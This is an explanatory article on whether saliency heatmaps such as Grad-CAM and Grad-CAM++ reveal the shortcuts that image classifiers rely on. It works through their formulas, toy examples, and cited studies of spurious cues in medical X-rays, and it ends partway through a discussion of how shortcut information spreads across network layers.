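# Do saliency heatmaps hide the shortcuts a classifier relies on, and what does circuit analysis add?

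## What are shortcuts, heatmaps and circuits?

An image classifier is a computer model that takes a picture and returns a label, such as the species of a bird or the presence of a disease. Most classifiers are neural networks, which learn their rule from a large collection of labelled pictures. Training adjusts millions of internal numbers until the network's answers match the labels, and any pattern that improves the match can become part of the rule, including one that nobody wanted. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) deliberately created such a case in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They took hand X-rays, which doctors use to judge how far a child's bones have developed, pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto the images from the pre-puberty group, and trained models to sort the X-rays by stage of development. In the models they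 went on to study, adding the tag to an X-ray from another group changed the answer to "pre-puberty" more than 85 per cent of the time.

The tag is a shortcut, which is a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has no proper connection with the task. Shortcuts are also called spurious features, confounders or "Clever Hans" cues, after a horse that seemed to answer questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) separates shortcuts by origin. Some exist in the world as well as in the dataset. For example, a watery background predicts "waterbird" because waterbirds live near water. Others come from how the data was collected, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures. Whether a cue is spurious also depends on the task, since someone classifying habitats would want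 the model to use the background.

Developers usually test a classifier by holding back a random part of their data, training on the rest, and counting how many of the held-back pictures the model labels correctly. This test cannot expose a shortcut, because a random split gives both parts the same regularities, shortcuts included. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows this with a toy problem. A small network was trained to tell stars from moons, with the stars always at the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network could solve the task by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position, and all three rules work equally well on new pictures made in the same way. When Geirhos and colleagues moved the shapes around, the network's accuracy fell to chance, so it had learned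 position.

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports results for a neural network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2 per cent of the images were labelled as pneumonia, and the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2 per cent were. The results are given as AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random sick patient above a random healthy one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A rule that ignored the image and ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861. The neural network reached 0.931 on held-back images from the same two sources, and 0.815 on images from a third, in Indiana. The Indiana set held only 39 pneumonia cases, so the last figure is rough (95 per cent interval 0.745 to 0.885), but the drop is larger than chance would explain.

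Testing a model at a new hospital will not expose every shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, so the tube shows up in many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung", and Zech and colleagues warn that a model may learn to detect the tube. Because this treatment is common, such a model might do well at other hospitals and still miss untreated patients, who are the ones who need a diagnosis. Whether the tube counts as a shortcut depends on the definition, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) finds no agreed formal one: some researchers define a shortcut by how accuracy holds up on new data, some by the lack of a causal link with the label, and some by how easily small disturbances break it. If the model does well elsewhere, the tube would not count under a definition based only on failure on new data, but it would under one based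 on the connection with the task. Applying the second definition requires someone who knows the task well enough to judge that connection.

### Reliance and representation

That a shortcut is available does not mean that a given model uses it. The direct test is to change the cue, leave the rest of the picture alone, and see what happens to the output. A classifier computes a class score for every possible label, a number that may be positive or negative, and answers with the label that scores highest. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, write the effect of a cue $q$ on the score $z_c$ of the predicted class $c$ as

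$$\Delta_q(x) = z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q}),$$

where $x$ is the original picture and $x^{\setminus q}$ the same picture without the cue. This difference is the model's reliance on the cue. Suppose the score for "pre-puberty" is 7 with the hospital tag and 3 without it: the reliance is 4, whether or not the final label changes. The measurement is only as good as the editing. If the eraser leaves a grey smudge, the smudge may move the score as well, which is why Wang and Lu discard pairs of images with conspicuous traces of editing or with changes to anything besides the cue.

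Adebayo and colleagues run the intervention in reverse, adding the tag to images that lack it and counting how often the model's answer switches to the tag's class. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) blanks out everything except the cue, and separately everything except the object, and compares the model's accuracy on each. These procedures can give different results for good reasons. If an X-ray shows both the tag and plainly immature bones, erasing the tag may not change the model's answer, even if adding the same tag to an older patient's X-ray does.

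It is easy to mistake something weaker for reliance. A model represents a cue if the cue can be recovered from the model's internal state, and a model can represent plenty that it does not use. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, explain why by way of the last step in a typical network. Everything before that step turns the picture into a list of numbers $h$, called features, and the last layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of them, $z_c = w_c \cdot h + b_c$. The constant $b_c$ cancels when one subtracts two scores, so

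$$\Delta_q(x) = w_c \cdot \big(h(x) - h(x^{\setminus q})\big).$$

Suppose two features have the values (3, 1) when the tag is present and (1, 3) when it is absent. If both weights are 1, the score is 4 either way, so the reliance is zero. But subtracting the second feature from the first gives 2 with the tag and −2 without it, so the tag's presence can always be determined from the features.

Real models also behave like this. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They used only sentence pairs in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe, a small second classifier, to predict tense from the models' internal state. For the simplest model, the probe was right 82.2 per cent of the time, compared with 82.4 per cent when the training data had mixed tenses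 and 50 per cent by guessing. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training. When those representations were randomly initialised instead, probe accuracy for this type of model dropped to about 60 per cent, still above chance.

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that the features of disease classifiers contain significant information about patients' age, sex and race, across several kinds of medical image. A probe that recovers this information gives a reason to test whether the classifier relies on it, but does not show that it does. Glocker and colleagues similarly conclude that retraining the last layer to predict a patient characteristic is not enough to establish that the disease model uses it.

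The data used to check a model for shortcuts can cause a related mistake. *ICON decomposition* (2026) trained a skin-cancer classifier on images with a microscope lens inserted as a shortcut for melanoma. It then checked whether the model relied on timestamps, which appeared in none of the training images, using test images in which timestamps and lenses tended to occur together. A method that only correlates cues with outputs could wrongly identify the timestamp as a shortcut the model uses.

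### Inside the network

Heatmaps and circuits both draw on the network's internal parts, which differ between the two common designs.

A convolutional network applies small pattern detectors, called channels, at every position in a picture. The grid of one channel's outputs for a picture is its feature map. An early channel might respond to edges of a certain slant, while a later one, which takes earlier feature maps as input, might respond to fur or wheels. The maps usually shrink from layer to layer. In the networks of Zech and colleagues, an X-ray of 224 by 224 pixels ends up as feature maps of 7 by 7 cells. Neighbouring cells are 32 pixels apart, so anything computed from that layer is coarse.

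A vision transformer first cuts the picture into square patches, commonly 16 pixels wide, and turns each into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Text models do the same with tokens, which are words and pieces of words. The vectors then pass through a series of layers, each with two kinds of component. Attention heads move information between positions. For each patch, a head computes how much weight to give every other patch and brings in a mix of their information according to those weights. MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks are small, plain networks that process each position separately. Both kinds of component add their output to the vector at each position. This running sum is called the residual stream, and it carries the results of earlier components to later ones. In most vision transformers, an extra position with no patch of its own gathers information from the others,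 and the class scores are computed from its vector.

In both designs, software can compute the gradient of a class score with respect to a pixel or any internal value. The gradient is the rate at which the score changes when that value changes very slightly. Computing the gradients for all pixels takes little computation because it needs only a single backward pass through the network. Gradients don't directly measure reliance, though, because removing a hospital tag is a large change. If the tag has already pushed the score onto a plateau, the gradient at the tag's pixels can be close to zero even though erasing the tag would lower the score a lot.

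### What a heatmap and a circuit claim to show

A heatmap, also called a saliency map or attribution map, scores each pixel, region or word by its importance to one prediction and displays the scores as colours. The simplest version, which *An Overview of Computational Approaches for Interpretation Analysis* (2018) uses as its illustration, colours each pixel by the size of its gradient. The Grad-CAM family, which includes the widely used Grad-CAM++, instead adds up the feature maps of one convolutional layer, weighting each by its contribution to the class. All these methods are meant to show which parts of a given image mattered for a given class, so a heatmap of the tagged X-ray should highlight the tag.

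A circuit is a subset of the model's components and connections that accounts for a stated behaviour, such as answering "teapot" to pictures of teapots. A proposed circuit is a claim about the model's computation. If it is right, one can disable or replace everything outside the circuit and most of the behaviour will remain; the share that remains is the circuit's faithfulness. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) gives a teapot circuit whose first layer contains one feature for a greyish tone and another for the bright glints on a shiny surface, which are visual properties rather than places in the picture. The paper also presents circuits for seven classes with known shortcuts, including hummingbird and freight car, and describes switching off one spurious feature in each. A person still has to name each feature by looking at what activates it, so a labelled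 circuit diagram is partly interpretation.

### Three ways for a heatmap to hide a shortcut

A heatmap can hide a shortcut only if the model relies on the cue in question. If the map leaves the tag dark and erasing the tag does not change the score, the map is correct. If the model does rely on the cue, there are three things a reader may fail to learn from the map.

In the simplest case, the model relies on a cue and the map does not mark the region that contains it. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, say that their method, which traces predictions back to parts of training images, revealed patch-based shortcuts that conventional attribution methods missed. Sometimes the cue is spread across most of the image, so there is hardly a distinct region to mark. When Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came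 from, on average about 36 of the 49 cells in its final grid were each enough to identify the NIH images with at least 95 per cent certainty.

When the shortcut is a hidden property, a heatmap marks the right place but doesn't show what the model used there. Geirhos and colleagues show a picture of a cat with the skin texture of an elephant, which standard networks label as an elephant. Shape and texture occupy the same pixels, so a bright patch over the animal could mean that the network used either one. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) says more generally that saliency maps highlight the pixels used for a prediction but do not explain how the model uses them. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes this as a gap between "where" and "what", which people fill by guessing. Heatmaps may also bias those guesses. In the user study *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional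 Neural Networks* (2020), participants who saw the maps named parts such as legs and tails as important to the model more often than those without maps, who more often named colour and background. Colour and background are common shortcuts, as is blur, which Adebayo and colleagues also planted in their images.

An engineer may know where a shortcut appears in an image and which property the model uses, such as the letters "MGH", but not which channels or attention heads carry that information to the class score. Heatmaps aren't designed to show this route, but it matters to anyone who wants to repair the model from the inside. Wang and Lu took pictures with a known shortcut, such as the background behind a bird, and replaced the network's internal state at the shortcut's position with the state from a matched picture without it. In the early layers, this undid the shortcut's effect on the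 score. From a median of 57 to 66 per cent of the way through the network, depending on the dataset and design, it mostly stopped working, because the shortcut's influence no longer depended on that position alone. Worst-group accuracy (accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst) was 6 to 9 percentage points higher with the best correction before that point than with the best one after it.

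## How does Grad-CAM++ turn a network's activity into a heatmap?

Grad-CAM++ follows two earlier methods, CAM (class activation mapping) and Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping). All three add up weighted feature maps and enlarge the result to the size of the picture. They differ mainly in how they get the weights.

### CAM

Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, introduced CAM for networks with a particular ending. Such a network averages each of its last feature maps down to one number, and a final layer computes every class score as a weighted sum of these averages. Write $A^k_{ij}$ for the value of channel $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$, $N$ for the number of positions in the map, and $w^c_k$ for the weight that the final layer gives channel $k$ for class $c$. Leaving out the constant term, as Zhou and colleagues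 do, the class score is

$$z_c = \sum_k w^c_k \Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}\Big) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

The two expressions contain the same terms in a different order. The bracket in the second one is the heatmap:

$$M^c_{ij} = \sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}.$$

Suppose a fur detector outputs 3 at some position and a wheel detector outputs 1, and their weights for "cat" are 2 and −1. The value of the cat map at that position is 2 × 3 − 1 × 1 = 5. The average of the whole map is the class score, so for this design CAM shows exactly how much each position in the last feature maps adds to the score.

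The method works only on networks with this ending. Many networks pass their last feature maps through several more layers, so they have no single weight per channel. Zhou and colleagues replaced those layers with the averaging step and retrained the networks, which lowered classification accuracy by 1 to 2 percentage points in most cases.

### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, avoided the retraining by using gradients as weights. For each channel, Grad-CAM computes the gradient of the class score with respect to every position in the feature map and takes the average:

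$$w^c_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c_{ij} = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k w^c_k A^k_{ij}\Big).$$

ReLU (rectified linear unit) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues added it because they wanted the map to show only evidence for the class, and negative positions probably belong to other classes in the picture. Without it, their maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

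In a network that ends the way CAM requires, the gradient at every position is the final-layer weight divided by $N$. Grad-CAM therefore produces the CAM map divided by $N$, with negative values set to 0. Dividing by $N$ doesn't change the picture, because the software usually rescales the finished map to run from 0 to 1.

In other networks the weights are approximate, because they are calculated as if everything after the feature maps were linear. The plateau problem with gradients therefore also affects the channel weights, and a channel that detects the hospital tag can end up with almost no weight.

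Selvaraju and colleagues usually apply the method to the last convolutional layer because its channels respond to things like object parts and it still has a grid of positions, which later layers may lack. When they tried earlier layers, the maps became worse at separating one class from another.

### The Grad-CAM++ weights

In *Grad-CAM++*, Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017) started from pictures with several objects of the same class. Two dogs seen from different angles may activate different channels, and the dog that covers fewer positions can fade from a Grad-CAM map. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a 2026 review, describes the advantage of Grad-CAM++ as better coverage of such cases, which is useful in pathology because one microscope slide can contain many tumour sites.

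Chattopadhyay and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary feature map of 80 positions. Three channels detect parts of the object, at 15, 4 and 2 positions. Each channel's value and gradient are both 1 where it detects something and 0 elsewhere. Averaging the gradients gives Grad-CAM weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80, so the smallest region ends up about 13 per cent as bright as the largest. The same could happen to a shortcut such as a hospital tag, which is small compared with a hand. If the tag has its own channel, that channel might get a low weight only because it is active in so few places.

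Grad-CAM++ replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients:

$$w^c_k = \sum_{i,j}\alpha^{kc}_{ij}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\frac{\partial Y_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\Big).$$

Here $Y_c$ is a smooth function of the class score, and $\alpha^{kc}_{ij}$ is a factor for each position:

$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2}}{2\,\dfrac{\partial^2 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^2} + \sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}\,\dfrac{\partial^3 Y_c}{(\partial A^k_{ij})^3}}.$$

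The second derivative is the rate at which the gradient changes, and the third is the rate at which the second changes. Grad-CAM++ then takes a weighted sum, applies ReLU, and enlarges the result, as Grad-CAM does.

Computing these derivatives sounds expensive, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues set $Y_c = \exp(z_c)$, which makes it easy. If the layers after the feature maps contain only linear steps and ReLUs, the class score has no curvature of its own, except at isolated kinks. All the curvature comes from the exponential. Writing $g$ for the ordinary gradient $\partial z_c/\partial A^k_{ij}$, the second derivative is $\exp(z_c)\,g^2$, the third is $\exp(z_c)\,g^3$, and the factor reduces to

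$$\alpha^{kc}_{ij} = \frac{g^2}{2g^2 + g^3\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}} = \frac{1}{2 + g\sum_{a,b} A^k_{ab}}.$$

The version people run needs only the first gradient and the sum of each feature map, even though the general formula contains higher derivatives. Where $g$ is zero, the middle expression is 0/0, and implementations set the factor to zero.

In the imaginary example, the three weights are proportional to 15/17, 4/6 and 2/4, or 0.88, 0.67 and 0.50. The smallest region is now 57 per cent as bright as the largest, instead of 13 per cent. Chattopadhyay and colleagues explain the idea with a simpler factor that would make all three regions equally bright, but the formula they derive only reduces the differences.

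### How different are the maps in practice?

In *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, Lerma and Lucas (2022) computed the position factors for VGG-16, a standard convolutional network, on 10,000 photographs. The term added to the 2 in the denominator was usually small, so most factors were close to 1/2. If every factor is 1/2, the weight is half the sum of the positive gradients. In the example with 80 positions, that would give weights of 7.5, 2 and 1, the same proportions as Grad-CAM. The correction for small regions works only when the added term is large, so it usually had little effect in VGG-16.

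Lerma and Lucas compared the finished maps by darkening each photograph wherever its heatmap was dark, feeding it back to the network, and recording the network's confidence in the correct class. On average (a geometric mean over 4,219 photographs), confidence was 1.24 times as high with Grad-CAM++ maps as with Grad-CAM maps. A simpler variant, which keeps Grad-CAM's plain average but sets negative gradients to zero, produced confidence 1.16 times as high as Grad-CAM. Confidence with Grad-CAM++ was 1.06 times as high as with the simpler variant, and this ratio fell to 1.01 when they took gradients of the class probabilities instead of the class scores.

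An experiment in the Grad-CAM++ paper supports the same conclusion. When Chattopadhyay and colleagues let negative gradients back into the weights but kept the position factors, the maps did worse than Grad-CAM on all three of their measures. Most of Grad-CAM++'s improvement over Grad-CAM therefore seems to come from dropping negative gradients, at least in VGG-16. Lerma and Lucas noticed that some software labelled "Grad-CAM" drops them too, so readers can't always tell from a heatmap's name which formula produced it.

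Lerma and Lucas also object to the derivation. Chattopadhyay and colleagues require the class score to equal the sum, over all channels, of the channel's weight times the total of its feature map. They insert the new weights into this equation, differentiate twice and solve for the factors. But there is one equation per class and one unknown factor for every position in every channel, so infinitely many sets of factors would satisfy it. The derivation also treats the factors as constants, although they depend on the feature maps. Lerma and Lucas compare this to solving $\alpha x = x^2$ by differentiating both sides, which gives $\alpha = 2x$ when the right answer is $\alpha = x$. The choice of exponential is also arbitrary, because $\exp(\lambda z_c)$ with any positive $\lambda$ would be just as smooth and would give different factors. The derivation therefore gives no special reason to trust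 the maps, although these objections don't prove that the maps are bad.

The denominator can also come close to zero, which produces very large factors. Lerma and Lucas found some as extreme as −1,398,101 and 559,241. This should do little harm in an ordinary convolutional network, because feature maps taken after a ReLU contain no negative values. The denominator can then approach zero only where the gradient is negative, and the formula multiplies those positions by zero.

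Vision transformers don't have this protection, because their internal values can be negative. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) used 1,000 photographs to measure how often the brightest point of a map fell inside a box drawn around the object. On ResNet-50, a convolutional network, Grad-CAM scored 0.98 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.97. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM scored 0.93 and Grad-CAM++ scored 0.49, below the 0.61 that a randomly chosen point would have scored. Nishankar and colleagues attribute this failure to the denominator. When every patch can influence every other through attention, the third-derivative term sums many positive and negative contributions and can cancel the rest of the denominator. On Swin-B, a transformer in which patches exchange information only within small windows, both methods scored 1.00.

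### What the 2017 tests measured

Chattopadhyay and colleagues introduced a measure called Average Drop, which also works by darkening the picture according to the heatmap. If the network's confidence falls from 0.8 to 0.4 when it is given only the highlighted parts, the drop is 50 per cent. A lower figure should mean that the heatmap has kept the parts the network relies on. The table gives the average for three convolutional networks on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the share of images on which Grad-CAM++ had the smaller drop.

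| Network | Average Drop, Grad-CAM | Average Drop, Grad-CAM++ | Images won by Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 82.86% | 62.75% | 86.56% |
| VGG-16 | 46.56% | 36.84% | 70.72% |
| ResNet-50 | 30.36% | 28.90% | 60.51% |

The advantage nearly disappears on ResNet-50. One likely reason is that ResNet-50 ends with the layers CAM requires, so the gradient is the same at every position in a channel. The number of positions an object covers then has no effect on the Grad-CAM weight, so the problem in the 80-position example doesn't arise.

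How much these figures mean depends on the measure. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) point out that a map highlighting the whole picture gets a perfect Average Drop, since it hides nothing. A map they made with the value 0.5 at all but two pixels also scored about as well as real heatmaps. For a stricter check, they trained networks on geometric shapes placed over busy backgrounds that gave no hint of the class, so they knew which pixels mattered. Of the measures they compared, Average Drop agreed least with the correct answer. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had anticipated part of this objection with a separate test, in which they kept the same share of pixels from Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps. Grad-CAM++ did at least as well at every share, so larger highlighted areas can't fully explain its results.

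Chattopadhyay and colleagues also showed pairs of maps for 250 images to 13 people with no background in the field, told them the class, and asked which map described the object better. They split one point per image among the answers, which gave Grad-CAM++ 109.69 points, Grad-CAM 56.08, and "same" 84.23. They take this as evidence that Grad-CAM++ inspires more trust in the model. But this is the wrong test for someone looking for shortcuts. Domeniconi and colleagues describe a tumour classifier whose positive X-rays all have a small cross at the bottom. A heatmap that marks the cross is correct, but a user who expects to see the tumour highlighted would probably reject it. Nishankar and colleagues' box test has the same bias, because a bird classifier that relies on water should produce a map that misses the bird. Chattopadhyay and colleagues did not test any model with a planted shortcut,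 so their results don't show whether Grad-CAM++ is better at revealing one.

### What each step throws away

Grad-CAM++ first loses information when it reduces a channel's gradients to a single weight. *One Size Doesn't Fit All* (2026) notes that the pattern of gradients within a feature map then has no direct influence on how the channel is scored. Suppose a channel detects lettering, and the class score depends on lettering only in the corner where the hospital tag sits. The method averages over the whole map and applies the resulting weight everywhere, so lettering in the middle of the picture lights up as well. A heatmap can therefore mark regions that have no effect on the score.

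Because the heatmap sums over channels, it doesn't show whether a value of 5 at some position came from one channel or from fifty. All classes share the same feature maps and differ only in their weights, so a position where most channels are active tends to be bright whichever class the user asks about. *CASE* (2025) reports that many methods of this type produce nearly identical maps for different classes, and that later variants of Grad-CAM do not fix this. However, Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph in which the "cat" map covers the cat and the "dog" map covers the dog.

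Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ discard negative evidence at different points. Grad-CAM sums all the channels, including those with negative weights, and then applies a ReLU. If a colour tint adds 3 at some position and a texture subtracts 3 there, the map is dark at that position, although removing either cue would change the score. Grad-CAM++ drops the negative gradients before the sum, so the same position would be bright and the map would not show the texture's opposing effect.

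A shortcut can also work by lowering the scores of the other classes. For example, the hospital tag might leave the "pre-puberty" score unchanged but reduce the scores of all the older groups. The tag could then decide the answer, but neither a map of the "pre-puberty" score nor a measure of reliance based on that score alone would show it. Selvaraju and colleagues partly address this by reversing the sign of the gradients to draw a second map, which shows what counts against a class. A map of this kind for the older groups could reveal the tag. Using class probabilities instead of scores may also help, because the probability of one class rises when the scores of the others fall.

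The enlarged map shows position only coarsely. Grad-CAM uses bilinear interpolation, which fills in the pixels between neighbouring cells by blending their values. On a 7 by 7 map with cells 32 pixels apart, a single bright cell becomes a soft patch about 64 pixels across. The blending creates the patch's smooth edges, which contain no information about the model. Zhou and colleagues removed some late layers from GoogLeNet, another convolutional network, to get a finer 14 by 14 map. The finer grid reduced the error rate for locating objects from 49.34 to 43.00 per cent, but the error rate for classifying them rose from 31.9 to 35.0 per cent. Earlier layers have even finer grids, such as 56 by 56, but Domeniconi and colleagues describe the resulting maps as noisier and less specific to the class.

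Rescaling the map to run from 0 to 1 removes its overall strength, so the brightest spot is always at 1, whether it accounts for most of the score or hardly any. Selvaraju and colleagues altered a photograph of a dog and a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, so that the network gave "airliner" a probability of more than 99.99 per cent. The Grad-CAM map for "tiger cat" still covered the cat, although the probability of that class was now about $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$. They present this as a sign that Grad-CAM is robust. It also means that a clear hot spot is no evidence that the network gives the class a high probability.

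### Two models with the same heatmap

A small example is enough to show that these losses can hide a shortcut completely. Take a network with two channels, each with a feature map of 2 by 2 positions. One channel detects a beak. The other detects a colour tint that happened to accompany the class in the training pictures. In the picture at hand, the tint lies exactly over the beak, so the two feature maps are the same:

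$$A^{\text{beak}} = A^{\text{tint}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The class score is a weighted sum of the channel averages, and both averages are 1. Model P has weights (1, 0) and uses only the beak. Model Q has weights (0, 1) and uses only the tint. Both models give the picture a score of 1.

For Grad-CAM, the gradient at each of the four positions is 1/4 in the channel the model uses and 0 in the other. The used channel therefore gets a weight of 1/4, so the top-left value of the heatmap is 1/4 × 4 = 1 and every other value is 0. P and Q use different channels, but the calculation is otherwise the same, so their heatmaps are identical.

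Grad-CAM++ does no better. With the exponential output, the position factor in the used channel is

$$\alpha = \frac{1}{2 + \tfrac{1}{4}\times 4} = \frac{1}{3}.$$

The gradient of $\exp(z_c)$ at each position is $e/4$, because the score is 1. Adding up the four positions gives a weight of $4 \times \tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{e}{4} = e/3$, or about 0.91. The unused channel has zero gradients, so its weight is zero. In both models the top-left value is $4e/3$, about 3.62, and the rest of the map is zero. After rescaling, the Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ maps are also identical to each other.

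If we remove the tint from the picture and leave the beak as it is, the tint channel falls to zero everywhere, so P still scores 1 and Q drops to 0. P's reliance on the tint is therefore 0 and Q's is 1, but a user could not tell which model is which from the heatmaps. A sharper map would not help, because the two cues occupy the same place. The models' channel weights differ, but the method loses that difference when it adds the channels together. Replacing the tint channel's values inside the network would also separate the models, and tests of circuits use this kind of replacement.

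*XMACNet* (2026) presents a classifier for chilli plant diseases. Its Grad-CAM++ maps highlight the diseased spots on the leaves and not the healthy tissue or the soil, and the paper concludes that the model focuses on biologically relevant features. P and Q call this kind of reasoning into question. The maps may be some evidence that the model doesn't rely on the soil, but they would look the same if it used a quirk of colour or lighting that coincided with the spots.

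The example of P and Q proves that two models can rely on different cues and still have the same heatmap. It doesn't show how often this happens in trained networks, where two channels would rarely have identical feature maps and most scores depend on hundreds of channels.

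## Does the highlighted region show where the model found its evidence?

The heatmaps of models P and Q marked the right corner of the picture but didn't show which property each model used there. Real heatmaps can also mark the wrong place. Sometimes the formula puts heat on positions that don't affect the score. In other cases, the formula describes the last feature maps accurately, but earlier layers have already moved information from one part of the picture to another.

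### Heat where nothing can affect the score

Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ give each channel one weight and apply it at every position, so they can highlight a position that has no effect on the class score. Suppose a fur-detecting channel has two positions, top and bottom, and outputs 2 at both. The later layers use only the top value, so the class score is 2 and changing the bottom value would not alter it. The gradients are 1 and 0, which average to 1/2, so Grad-CAM gives both positions a value of 1. Grad-CAM++ gives the channel a weight of $e^2/6$, so both positions get $e^2/3$. After rescaling, both methods show the top and bottom as equally bright.

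Averaging gradients can also hide a cue. Suppose a lettering detector's output raises the score at the top position and lowers it equally at the bottom. A hospital tag at the top produces an output of 3 there and 0 at the bottom. Erasing the tag would reduce the score from 3 to 0, but the gradients of 1 and −1 average to zero, so the Grad-CAM map is dark. Grad-CAM++ ignores the negative gradient, so its map marks the tag.

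Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2025), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, studied the first kind of error, both in theory and in a trained network. The theory concerns a small network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each block of cells, and one linear layer. They set every weight from the lower half of the pooled maps to zero, so that half cannot affect the score, apart from a little overlap at the border. They drew all the other weights at random from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\tau^2$. With more than 20 channels, the expected Grad-CAM value at a position is at least

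$$\frac{V-20}{\sqrt{V}}\,\sqrt{\frac{h'w'}{16\pi}}\;\frac{\tau^2}{hw}\;\lVert m\rVert_2 .$$

Here $V$ is the number of channels, $h \times w$ is the size of the feature maps, $h' \times w'$ is their size after pooling, and $m$ is the image patch that feeds into the position. The last factor is the square root of the sum of the patch's squared pixel values, so the bound is positive wherever the patch is not completely black, including in the disconnected half.

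This is an average over random networks, so the theorem does not imply that the heatmap highlights the unused half for every network. In any one network, the weighted sum at a disconnected position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU turns the negative sums into zeros, which leaves a positive average. Networks with random weights have also learned nothing yet, which Taimeskhanov and colleagues name as the main limit of their analysis.

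They then trained a variant of VGG-16 on ImageNet, permanently setting the weights from the bottom nine rows of its last 14 by 14 feature maps to zero. Cells in the other five rows draw on pixels well below their own position, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows (24 per cent) have no influence on the output. The network's top five answers still included the correct class for 87.0 per cent of the validation images, compared with 90.4 per cent for the same network with those weights intact.

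The test pictures showed two objects of the same class, one above the other, with the lower one inside the strip that has no influence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues spliced one set together from ImageNet photographs and made the other with a generative model. For each heatmap, they divided the square root of the sum of squared values in the strip by the same quantity for the whole map. On a scale of 0 to 100, a correct map scores 0 and a uniformly bright one about 49. Grad-CAM scored 22.7 on the spliced pictures and 21.6 on the generated ones. Grad-CAM++ did worse, at 28.8 and 28.5, probably because it has no negative channel weights, so nothing in the strip cancels out.

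Any network whose later layers treat positions differently can produce a milder form of the error seen in the artificial network with a blocked strip. Taimeskhanov and colleagues also did not train their network to fool Grad-CAM, unlike Heo and colleagues, who did this with other networks in 2019. False highlighting can suggest a shortcut that the model doesn't use, such as a hospital tag, or reassure a doctor that a model uses the hand bones when it ignores them.

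### HiResCAM and its conditions

Of the eight methods in this experiment, only HiResCAM scored 0 on both sets. Draelos and Carin, who proposed it in 2021, had already objected to the single weight per channel. HiResCAM skips the averaging and multiplies each value in a feature map by its own gradient:

$$H^c_{ij} = \sum_k \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}.$$

In the fur example, this gives 2 at the top and 0 at the bottom, which is what each position adds to the score.

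If a single linear layer connects the feature maps to the score, the result is exact, and the values of $H^c$ add up to the class score, apart from the constant term. If several layers with ReLUs follow, the gradients describe how the score changes only for small changes around the current picture. A position that cannot affect the score still has a gradient of zero, which is why the blocked strip stayed dark. But HiResCAM does not solve the plateau problem, so it can still leave a hospital tag dark.

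In ResNet-50, the gradient is the same at every position of a channel, so the repaired method, HiResCAM, gives the same map as Grad-CAM, apart from how the two treat negative values.

### Information that has moved

Even an exact account of the last feature maps can mislead, because convolutions and attention heads mix information from different positions. A cell over a bird in the last layer may also contain information about the water around it.

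The swapping experiment by Wang and Lu measures how far this has gone at each layer. Let $h_l(u;x)$ be the list of values at position $u$ in layer $l$ for the original picture, $h_l(u;x^{\setminus q})$ the same for the copy without the cue, and $Q_l$ the set of positions that the cue covers. The locality of the cue is the share of the difference between the two runs that still lies at those positions:

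$$L_l = \frac{\sum_{u \in Q_l} \lVert h_l(u;x) - h_l(u;x^{\setminus q})\rVert_2}{\sum_{u} \lVert h_l(u;x) - h_l(u;x^{\setminus q})\rVert_2}.$$

The second measure uses the swap itself. If $z_c^{(l)}$ is the class score after a swap at the cue's positions in layer $l$, the withdrawability of the cue is

$$W_l = \frac{z_c(x) - z_c^{(l)}}{z_c(x) - z_c(x^{\setminus q})}.$$

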